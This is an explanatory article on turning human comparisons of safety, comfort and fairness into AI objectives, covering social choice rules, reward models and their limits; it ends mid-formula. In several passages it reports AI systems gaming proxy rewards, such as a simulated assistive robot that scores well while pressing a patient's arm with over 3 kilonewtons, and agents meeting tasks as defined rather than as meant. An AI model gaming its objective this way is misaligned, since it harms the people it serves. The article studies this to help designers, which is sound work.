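# Aggregating human preferences on safety, fairness and effectiveness into AI objectives

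## Turning human judgements into an AI system's objective

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgements into a single ranking or decision, as in an election or a judged skating contest. Designers of AI systems use it because people can often tell which of two behaviours is safer, fairer or more useful even when nobody can write that judgement as a formula for a computer to follow. If enough people compare enough behaviours, their answers can be used in place of the formula.

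An AI system that acts needs an objective to choose between possible actions. A driving program, for example, can take only one of many possible paths at any moment, so it needs a way to rank them. A system's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward function that scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to raise the score.

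The score an AI system optimises is not the same as what its designer wants. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a robot arm must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds, and its reward function is the sum of three terms, for reaching, lifting and holding. The designer can only find out whether this sum captures the task by training a policy on it and watching what happens, then revising the sum and training again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the general problem. A true reward r* would give every outcome its real worth to the designer, but r* is too complex to write out exactly, so the system optimises a proxy r̂ instead. Where the two differ, a capable system may find outcomes that score well on r̂ but poorly on r*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents with a fixed objective often satisfy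 the task as the researchers defined it and not as they meant it, and advises designers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

### Three aims that resist a formula

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that this phrase is already the legal benchmark for human driving. When the department asked people what the phrase means, no clear definition emerged, according to its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Members of the public in six workshops could readily describe such driving, but they described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting speed to the conditions, rather than statistics.

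Some people proposed a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department considered this and left it out of the draft. British trials are too small to show with statistical confidence whether a fleet meets such a target, safety varies between types of road, and collision figures become available only after the cars are on the road, too late for the official who must decide whether to authorise them. The draft instead has ten principles, including that vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner". That is specific enough for a driving examiner to apply, but not for an optimiser. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British Insurance Brokers' Association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

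Fairness is even harder, because people disagree about what it is. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Facebook users, according to MediaLaws in *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. KVIA, an American television station, reported that advertisements for mechanics had gone mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, says the institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise it.

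Which formula would fulfil that duty is not obvious. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) describes fairness as an "essentially contested concept" and gives several readings of it. A system is group fair if it produces similar outcomes for different groups, which for the mechanic's job might mean showing the advertisement to equal shares of men and women. It is individually fair if it treats similar people similarly, which might mean showing the advertisement to everyone with the same record of interest in such work. If more men than women have that record, the two formulas require showing the advertisement to different sets of people. A procedural reading concerns how the system reaches its decisions and who had a say in designing it, which neither formula covers.

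An assistive device can do its job and still hurt its user. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. Language models wrote its reward function, and the trained policy reached at least 75% on the benchmark's own score. At one point, however, it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy also did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences.

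The same experiment is a reason to be cautious about relying on people who only watch the robot. Two of the researchers rated videos for whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings tracked the benchmark's scores fairly closely on simpler manipulation tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.36 on the assistive tasks. Contact force is hard to see on video, but a patient would have felt it at once. Who judges the robot, and from what position, can therefore matter as much as the question they are asked.

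Real devices have a less obvious version of the problem. Users of artificial arms tend to value reliability, comfort and ease of use more than maximal dexterity, but much of the engineering has gone into dexterity. *Upper limb prostheses*, a clinical review, finds that users still reject expensive devices at high rates.

Designers usually substitute measurable stand-ins for aims that are hard to measure. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) notes that an aim like minimising passenger discomfort is not directly measurable. It instead uses trip duration in seconds for time, peak acceleration or jerk for collisions, and a satisfaction rating for comfort. Shi and Knox warn that a system may game these stand-ins, and they suggest using several at once, chosen so that gaming all of them together would require something close to the behaviour the designer wanted. This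 may work for some aims, but it leaves open how much each measurement should count, which Shi and Knox also settle by asking people.

### The 2020 proposal

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) gives three examples, in its broader-impact statement, of objectives that designers need to align with human values: safety for autonomous vehicles, fairness for recommender systems and effectiveness of assistive medical devices. It describes such criteria as "often hard to encode mathematically". The paper proposes having people compare options on each criterion separately and then aggregating their answers.

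The method leaves one large decision to the designer, who must declare which combinations of scores on the separate criteria are acceptable. Bhatia and colleagues call these combinations the target set, and their method looks for the randomised choice whose worst-case scores come closest to it, called the Blackwell winner. They also warn in the statement that a badly chosen target set could lead to "unexpected behavior in the real world". The paper's only experiment was on simulated driving, so what the statement says about recommenders and medical devices is a hope that the paper has not tested.

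Splitting a question into separate criteria may make it easier to answer. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, argue that people find it easier to compare two essays on novelty, clarity or correctness than to say which is better overall, and easier to compare two cities on food or nightlife than as holiday destinations. Bhatia and colleagues cite psychological research on how people fall back on simple heuristics when a question is complicated. The argument is plausible, but it is a premise in both papers, and neither set of experiments was designed to test it.

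### Comparisons, win shares and mixtures

The basic unit of data is the pairwise comparison, in which a person judges which of two options is better on a stated criterion, such as comfort or collision risk. An option's win share against another is the fraction of their comparisons on that criterion that it wins.

An invented example, which later sections use again, shows how these fit together. A company has two driving policies. Policy A brakes and corners gently, and policy B gets there sooner. The company shows both to a large group of riders and asks which is more comfortable and which is quicker. If 90% find A more comfortable and 20% find A quicker, A's win share against B is 0.9 on comfort and 0.2 on speed.

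A preference matrix holds the win shares for all pairs of options on one criterion, so the example has two of them, which stand side by side here:

| | Comfort, against A | Comfort, against B | Speed, against A | Speed, against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Policy B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The entry comparing an option with itself is one half by convention, and the two entries for any pair add up to one because B wins whenever A does not. The company therefore had to collect only one number for each criterion's matrix when comparing two policies. Five policies would require ten numbers per matrix, one for each pair.

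The company need not pick A or B outright. A randomised policy picks among other policies with fixed probabilities, and a car can draw afresh several times in one journey, as the cars in Bhatia and colleagues' simulation did. Let R be the policy that uses A half the time and B half the time. Bhatia and colleagues assume that on a single criterion the win share of a mixture is the average of the win shares of its parts. Against A, then, R scores

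- on comfort, ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.30;
- on speed, ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.65.

Against B, the same calculation gives R 0.70 on comfort and 0.35 on speed. R does worse than the better of A and B on each criterion, but its lowest score is 0.30, compared with 0.2 for A (on speed) and 0.1 for B (on comfort).

### What one overall vote leaves out

The company could instead have asked each person only which policy is better, all things considered. The answer is that person's overall preference. Suppose 60% choose A, the figure Bhatia and colleagues use in their example of a comfortable policy and a fast one. The company would probably deploy A.

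But the same 60% can come from very different results. A might be slightly better than B on both comfort and speed, so the choice is easy. Or A's win share might be 0.9 on comfort and 0.2 on speed, which means four riders in five find A slower and the company ought to look for a third policy.

Applying the averaging rule to the overall vote doesn't help either. The rule would give R a win share of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.45 against A, so R would lose, and in general no mixture of two policies could beat both of them. But in Bhatia and colleagues' illustration, a majority prefers the half-and-half mixture to either policy because it is tolerable on both criteria. Their numbers are illustrative, though they report a similar trend in their driving experiment. If riders do judge mixtures this way, the designer cannot learn it from overall votes on A and B, however many people vote.

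Ninety percent of riders said that A is more comfortable, and 80% said that B is quicker. If the same riders answered both questions, at least 70% said both. Most riders therefore agree about the facts and face the same trade-off between comfort and speed, so the conflict is not between one group that likes comfort and another that likes speed.

### Aggregating across people and across criteria

Preferences can be aggregated across people, by combining different people's answers to the same question, or across criteria, by combining answers to different questions about the same options. An overall vote does both, but each voter privately weighs criteria such as comfort and speed before the votes are added up. Bhatia and colleagues instead count people's votes on each criterion first, then leave the weighing of criteria to the designer, who must do it where others can see and object. But the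 resulting win shares, unlike an overall vote, don't reflect how much any particular rider cares about comfort.

One difficulty in aggregating judgements across people is that they may not be answering the same question. Kiva is a lending platform whose recommender influences which loans its lenders see. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have found many interpretations of fairness among the people the recommender affects. A win share for "fairer" on such a platform could average judgements based on several criteria.

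Criteria can be hard to combine because they may depend on one another. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls preferences separable when a person's view on one issue does not change with what happens on the others. A designer can then settle each issue by itself. The chapter's counter-example is a language model that should be both helpful and harmless. A very helpful answer may necessarily carry some risk of harm, so a judgement about one quality affects what people want from the other.

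The two also interact, because people can agree about the scores but disagree about the weights. In Xiong and Singh's model of this case, every group shares the same underlying score on each criterion, but the groups combine the scores differently. For cars, that would mean everyone agrees how comfortable A is, but some care about comfort more than others. The model would then treat the answers of the 10% of riders who found B more comfortable as noise. They may be noise, but the model can't represent the possibility that these riders really do experience the cars differently, for example because they get carsick at low speeds.

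Most deployed systems do not keep these criteria separate. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score well on a model of human judgements, maximises a single number. The paper classes methods that steer several scores towards a target set as a research formulation, not mainstream practice.

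### The order of the work

A designer who keeps the criteria separate starts by choosing them. The example uses only comfort and speed, but a real car would also need at least collision risk. People then compare the options on each criterion, and the designer pools their answers into one preference matrix per criterion. The designer combines the criteria only after this, using fixed weights, a target set or some other rule, to obtain a policy or a mixture of policies. Fixed weights are the usual choice, but no weights on comfort and speed would rank the mixture R above both A and B.

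The last step is to test the chosen policy by returning to the overall question of which policy people prefer when they see it next to its rivals. Bhatia and colleagues, who give their wording in the 2021 version of their paper, asked people to select the policy they would prefer when riding to their destination.

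## Choosing the criteria and collecting the judgements

Someone has to choose the criteria before anyone can compare two cars. In the driving study by Bhatia and colleagues, the researchers chose the five criteria before the participants rated how much each one mattered to them.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses who should have a say. It starts from everyone the system will affect, which for a self-driving car includes cyclists and pedestrians as well as riders. A developer who cannot ask all of them could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let those affected choose representatives. The paper is mainly about who judges an AI system's outputs, but a developer could use the same methods to decide who draws up the list of criteria. Riders would probably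 name comfort and speed, while a cyclist might name the gap a car leaves when it overtakes, which few riders have reason to think of.

Different criteria may also need different judges. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that handles objects. An ordinary operator can reliably see whether it picked up the object and put it in the right place, but it takes an expert to judge how stable the grip was or how much the movement will wear the machine over the years. Pooling all these answers would dilute the experts' judgements, so Adikari and colleagues train a separate reward model (a model that learns from human judgements to score behaviour) on each judge's answers. However, their formal set-up assumes that every judge responds to the same underlying scores and only weighs them differently, so it doesn't cover an operator who cannot see the wear at all.

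### Wording the questions

Every question should be worded so that a higher win share is better. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, asked which car was "less aggressive". A designer who has asked which was "more aggressive" can subtract each win share from one, so that 0.3 on "more aggressive" becomes 0.7 on "less aggressive".

The later steps in Bhatia and colleagues' method require that if a combination of scores is acceptable, any combination at least as high on every criterion is acceptable too. This is reasonable for collision risk, if a higher score means less risk. It is less reasonable for "more conservative", another of their criteria, because a car can be so cautious that it never pulls out of a side road. Asking which car was less conservative doesn't help, because too little caution is also bad. The designer could instead ask which car was closer to the right level of caution.

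### Comparisons or ratings

Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to be natural to give, informative about what people value and usable for training. Comments in an open text box are natural and informative but hard to train on with current methods. Sorting answers alphabetically is easy and gives usable data, but it doesn't show what people value. Comparisons and numerical ratings can meet all three requirements, and the choice between them depends on which problems worry the designer more.

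Ratings are easier to exaggerate than pairwise comparisons. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would produce an average of 5, but a rating of 0 would lower the average to 4, closer to the 3 the evaluator wants. Using the median instead of the average can guard against this, since the median would be 6 either way. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator can still lie about which answer is better, but can't give the vote more weight by exaggerating how much better it is.

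Comparisons, however, do not show the size of the difference. The 90% of riders who found A more comfortable may have barely noticed a difference, or B may have made them sick. This could be serious for collision risk, because riders might agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference and split evenly over a large one they cannot see from the back seat. A designer who needs to know the size has to ask for ratings as well, or measure it some other way.

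### Splitting the overall question

The case for asking about each criterion separately is that people simplify hard questions. A rider asked which car is better overall may remember one sharp corner and answer on that alone. Bhatia and colleagues support this with 1974 research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, but that research was mostly about how people estimate probabilities and quantities. It doesn't show that narrower questions would stop riders from taking shortcuts.

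One reason to doubt it is the halo effect, in which a person's general liking for something affects their judgement of its separate qualities. In the running example, 90% of riders find A more comfortable, 20% find it quicker and 60% prefer it overall. Suppose a representative half of the riders ignore the question and tick their overall favourite each time. A's win share on comfort becomes ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75, and on speed it becomes ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4. The company would still see a conflict between comfort and speed, but a much milder one than riders experience. If everyone answered this way, A's share would be 0.6 on both questions, the same as in the overall vote.

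Splitting a judgement into separate criteria can also remove context that people need. A rider judging comfort alone may mark a car down for braking hard, but the same rider would have approved if the question had mentioned that a child had just stepped into the road. Changing the weight on comfort afterwards cannot fix this, because the win share mixes necessary braking with careless braking. Asking about the two situations separately would help but would require more questions. The problem also affects language models that act as judges, in which researchers have measured inconsistency between joint and separate verdicts.

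Conitzer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each person ranks the options overall, then justifies the ranking by reporting how well each option satisfies several principles from a fixed menu. The system learns to score options on each principle and to combine those scores into an overall rating. This lets people consider the whole situation while producing data on each criterion. But it may worsen the halo effect, because people who have just ranked an option first have a reason to rate it highly on every principle.

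### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose a company uses five criteria (comfort, smoothness, speed, collision risk and predictability) and gives each a weight of 20%. If riders treat comfort and smoothness as nearly the same thing, that one quality gets 40% of the weight, twice as much as collision risk.

This can change which car wins. Suppose A's win share against B is 0.9 on comfort and smoothness and 0.3 on each of the other three criteria. With five equal weights, A scores 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.54 and beats B. If the company merges comfort and smoothness and gives the resulting four criteria 25% each, A scores 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.45 and loses, even though people's judgements of the cars are the same.

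Conitzer and colleagues point out that criteria can be treated as voters, each with its own ranking of the options. A duplicated criterion then gets two votes. Online elections have a similar weakness when one person can register several accounts.

Asking people for the weights doesn't necessarily prevent double counting. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, "less aggressive" and "more conservative" together received 39% of the average weight, close to the 40% they would get if all five criteria were weighted equally. This is double counting if participants saw no difference between the two. A designer can look for duplicates by checking whether two criteria have similar win shares for every pair of options, but this check is imperfect. The halo effect can make distinct criteria look alike, and two criteria may give similar results for the five cars tested but different results for a sixth that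 brakes gently and collides with objects.

### Leaving a criterion out

A missing criterion can do more damage than a duplicated one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective omits something people care about. The model represents the world as a list of numerical attributes, and people want more of every one. Limited resources prevent the system from raising them all indefinitely, and each attribute has a minimum value. The objective rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The system gradually changes the world to push this objective as high as possible.

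If that process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above it, the system could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The service's true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the service starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

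| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The service improves at first because there are spare resources to use. After that, the system can raise revenue and engagement only by reducing diversity and well-being, and the service ends up worse than it began. A designer who watched only the objective would see steady progress. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true worth rose and then fell whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

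A stronger theorem assumes that states of the world far enough away in any direction are either unreachable or bad. True worth can then end up below any given level, provided the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute is low enough.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows why that proviso matters with a case in which true worth is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the system maximises only happiness. If both start at 2, the system finishes with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the initial total of 4. If both start at 3, the same finish is worse than the initial total of 6. Neth also objects that the assumption behind the stronger result rules out any measure of worth with a lowest possible value, even though optimising an incomplete objective can plainly do harm under such a measure.

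Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every reachable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Then maximising the incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. This test is more useful to designers, who can ask of each feature they might omit whether people would accept losing it in exchange for any achievable gain elsewhere. Neth also compares what people would give up to find and use the true measure of worth with what they would lose by doing without it. In the example, the best reachable total is about 6.6, so optimising happiness alone gives up about 2.4.

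Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is to revise the objective at regular intervals to include whichever attributes matter most at that moment relative to the resources they use. This produces improvement only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In their model, combining the two remedies and choosing the most and least valuable attributes at each step leads to the best reachable state. For a company with a fleet of cars, the second remedy would mean asking the public new questions after deployment, including some about attributes missing from the original list.

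A missing criterion is less dangerous when the designer is only choosing among five finished cars, because the harm is limited by how much those five differ on that criterion. The danger is much greater when the designer trains a reward model on the answers and lets a system search for whatever scores highest.

Even if the list of criteria is complete, an AI system can produce a bad outcome by weighting them differently than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates. If people value 2a + b and the system maximises a + 2b, it may produce much more b than they want. The outcome will still be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. But some objective of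 this kind leads to the Pareto-optimal outcome that people like least. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves that such objectives exist but doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

### When people cannot say which is better

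A survey that offers only two answers forces a choice on people who may not have one. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four responses:

- the first option is better;
- the second option is better;
- the two are equally good;
- the two are incomparable, so none of the other answers fits.

People may give the last answer because the question is unclear, because they lack information, or because one car is safer, the other is faster, and neither advantage is enough to decide between them. Developers commonly discard such answers as noise. Drago and colleagues argue that when the answer reflects a trade-off like the one between the cars, discarding it loses evidence of where the criteria conflict. Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which participants reacted to a hard choice this way, becoming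 indecisive about who should receive a kidney.

Drago and colleagues' model gives each option a hidden score on each of d criteria. Let δ be the list of differences between the first option's scores and the second's. Each response then gets a strength:

- first is better: half the sum of δ;
- second is better: minus half the sum of δ;
- equally good: a constant α;
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β.

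The constants α and β represent how readily the person gives the last two responses, and γ how sensitive they are to conflict. The probability of a response is *e* raised to its strength, divided by the total of the same quantity for all four. With two criteria and illustrative values of α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the probabilities are as follows (rounded, so rows may not add up to exactly one):

| First option's lead on comfort and speed | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
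|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| +3 and −3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

If people had to pick a side, the last two rows would look identical, with half choosing each option, even though the cars are the same in one row and opposites in the other. Bhatia and colleagues' preference matrices have this limitation because the two entries for any pair must add up to one.

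The fourth response, "incomparable", is harder to learn from. Fitting a model means searching for the scores that minimise a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts people's answers. The search is easiest when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because going downhill then always leads to the lowest point. But "incomparable" has to be likely when the first option leads by a lot on comfort and trails by a lot on speed, and likely again when the leads are reversed. Halfway between these cases the options are equal, and "equally good" should be the most likely response. In the example above, the loss for an "incomparable" answer is 0.45 at either extreme and rises to 1.74 in the middle, so it is not convex. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases can have a convex loss for all four responses.

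The search may therefore stop at a solution that is not the best. The guarantee for such solutions includes an error term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. There is an efficient way to find the best solution for two criteria, but the problem is open for three or more.

These answers also do not fully determine the hidden scores. With two criteria, the model can recover the scores except for which criterion is which and how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same answers. The fourth response therefore cannot replace asking about each criterion by name. It may still be useful within a single criterion, where riders should have no conflict to report. If many riders say they cannot tell which car is "safer", the word may cover two things, such as frequent small bumps and rare serious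 crashes, and the designer should consider splitting the question.

### The cost of asking

Five options form ten pairs, so asking about every pair on five criteria takes 50 questions per person. The overall question adds ten more. With 50 people, the company collects 2,500 answers on the separate criteria, but each win share is based on only 50 of them.

The standard error of a win share p from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when p is one half, where 50 people give √(0.25/50), or about 0.07. A measured win share of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.64. Fifty people are enough to establish that A is more comfortable when 90% of riders say so, but not to tell a 55% majority from a tie. Halving the error would take 200 people.

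Adding an option requires more new questions than adding a criterion. A sixth criterion would bring the 50 questions to 60, but a sixth option would bring them to 75, and ten options would need 225. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed for a given accuracy in the final choice grows with the square of the number of options and in proportion to the number of criteria. They also show that, for a broad class of target sets, no method can do much better when the questions are chosen at random. They leave open whether choosing the questions more cleverly would help. Adikari and colleagues selected the pairs for which their reward models' predictions were least certain, and found only a modest gain over random pairs.

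A company can spread the work by recruiting 250 people and giving each of them ten pairs to judge on a single criterion. It still gets 2,500 answers, with the same standard errors, and nobody has to answer 50 questions. People who judge only speed also cannot copy their answers from the comfort question, although a general liking for one car may still influence them. However, because each person judges only one criterion, the company cannot check whether the riders who find A more comfortable are also the ones who find it slow.

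## Combining the judgements of many people

The company has to combine many riders' judgements on one criterion into a single result. With two cars this is easy, because most riders prefer the car with a win share above one half on that criterion. With three or more, sensible rules can produce different winners from the same answers.

Suppose five riders rank cars K, L and M for comfort. Three rank K first, L second and M third, and the other two rank L first, M second and K third. K beats each other car by three votes to two. That makes K the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a majority comparison. The Borda count instead gives a car two points for each rider who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second. L gets seven points and K gets six, so L wins. Borda points always produce the same order as average win shares, which here are 0.7 for L and 0.6 for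 K.

Each result has something in its favour. A majority wants K, but two riders in five find it the least comfortable of the three, while nobody finds L the least comfortable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favours options that are broadly acceptable. The usual criticism is that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

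### When majorities form a cycle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, who become riders here:

| Riders | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | K | L | M |
| 4 | K | M | L |
| 9 | L | M | K |
| 4 | M | K | L |
| 2 | M | L | K |

Twelve of the 23 prefer K to L, 13 prefer L to M, and 15 prefer M to K. Every rider has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. Three well-known voting rules elect three different cars. The Borda count elects M, with 25 points against 24 for L and 20 for K. Instant runoff eliminates M, which has the fewest first places, and K then beats L. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, which is K's over L, and so elects L.

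Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a voting rule for three or more options can meet two conditions only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it copies one person's ranking whatever the others think. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking without cycles. The first condition is that if everyone prefers K to L, the collective ranking must put K above L. The second is that the collective order of K and L must depend only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that designers have to relax the second condition and let other options influence the order of K and L.

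The Borda count does relax it, sometimes with odd effects. Suppose the company adds a repainted copy of M, and riders split evenly between M and the copy. M's average win share falls from 0.543 to 0.529, while L's rises from 0.522 to 0.536, because L now has two opponents it beats. L becomes the winner although no rider has changed their mind about L and M. This matters in practice because the policies a designer compares from one training run may include many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models also produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

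### The von Neumann winner

Cycles are less of a problem if a designer is willing to randomise. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed the von Neumann winner, a randomised choice that wins at least half the time against every option.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Rock has a win share of 1 against scissors and 0 against paper, and whichever option a player always chooses, another beats it every time. A player who picks each option a third of the time scores, against rock,

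⅓ × 0.5 (rock) + ⅓ × 1 (paper) + ⅓ × 0 (scissors) = 0.5.

The result is the same against paper and scissors. Any other mixture does worse against at least one move. For example, a player who picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each scores only 0.375 against paper.

Such a mixture exists for every preference matrix. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a mixture of the same cars. The first player tries to maximise the win share of the first mixture against the second, and the second player tries to minimise it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the highest win share the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can limit it. The players choose from the same cars and their win shares add up to one, so neither has an advantage and this value must be one half. Some mixture therefore guarantees a win share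 of at least one half against every car and every mixture of cars.

For the 23 riders, the von Neumann winner gives K a probability of 3/11, L 7/11 and M 1/11. M won the Borda count but gets the smallest share. If the company adds the repainted copy, the two versions of M split the 1/11. Halpern and colleagues warn that this protection covers only exact copies, and that even a very close copy can change the mixture. When there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

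Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million preference matrices from a set of 136 programs that rank search results, using simulated clicks as the judgements. Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as the researchers compared more programs. But the von Neumann winner usually consisted of one program or three, and never more than five, so a designer who adopts the rule would probably not have to run dozens of policies at once. Bhatia and colleagues use a target set to extend the von Neumann winner to several criteria.

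Like the other rules, the von Neumann winner depends entirely on win shares, so an option that every rider finds slightly better still gets a win share of 1.0. Suppose M makes four riders in ten sick but is a little smoother than L for the other six. M's win share against L is 0.6, so every rule described so far would choose M over L.

### How a reward model combines people

Many developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a reward model to them, without ever choosing a voting rule. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option i a score rᵢ and predicts that a person will prefer i to j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Developers fit the model by finding the scores that best predict people's answers.

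The model treats the answers as noisy readings of one shared set of scores. When people really disagree, fitting it amounts to applying a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues prove that if every option can have its own score and there is enough data, the fitted scores rank the options by the Borda count. At the best fit, each option's average predicted win share must equal its average observed win share, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. Options with higher scores always have higher average predicted win shares, so the scores put the options in the same order as their observed win shares, which is how the Borda count ranks them.

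Fitting the model to the 23 riders, with every pair compared equally often, shows what it leaves out:

| Pair | Observed win share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| K over L | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| L over M | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| M over K | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The predictions are all 0.08 too low because of the cycle, which no set of scores can represent. The fitted model ranks M above L even though most riders prefer L to M.

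### What the axioms require

Social choice theorists often judge a rule by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers K to L, K gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does.

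The Borda count satisfies unanimity but not majority consistency. For the five riders at the start of this section, the majority ranking is K, L, M, but the Borda count puts L first.

Real reward models do worse because they have to score options they have never seen. They cannot give each option its own score, so they compute scores from features, such as a car's peak braking force and journey time. Ge and colleagues study models that multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. They prove that fitting such a model with Bradley-Terry, or with any of a wide class of convex losses, can violate both axioms. Halpern and colleagues explain how this can happen even when everyone agrees. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, so if most of them concern braking, the best overall fit may reverse a unanimous judgement about something else.

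Ge and colleagues show that any rule for these models that uses only the majority's preference in each pair of options must sometimes violate unanimity. They construct a different rule that meets both axioms, partly by forbidding any reversal of a unanimous preference. A less drastic change may be enough, since *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss enforces both axioms. But none of these methods recovers how strongly people feel, because both axioms concern only the order of the options.

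### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much worse off people can be when a method lacks information about how strongly they feel. In their model, each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each option and prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably people choose the option they like more. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people could have been twice as well off on average in that worst case.

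The loss can occur when a few people care a lot and many care a little. Suppose β is 5 and there are many cars. A fifth of riders get a utility of 1 from car X and 0 from every other car. The remaining riders get 0 from X and 0.1 from every other car. X's average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 average of each other car. The riders who love X choose it 99% of the time, and the remaining riders, who are nearly indifferent, choose it 38% of the time. X's win share against any other car is therefore 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.50, and the other cars tie with one another. If each rider makes only one comparison, every pair of cars is split about evenly, and no rule can find X except by luck.

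Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

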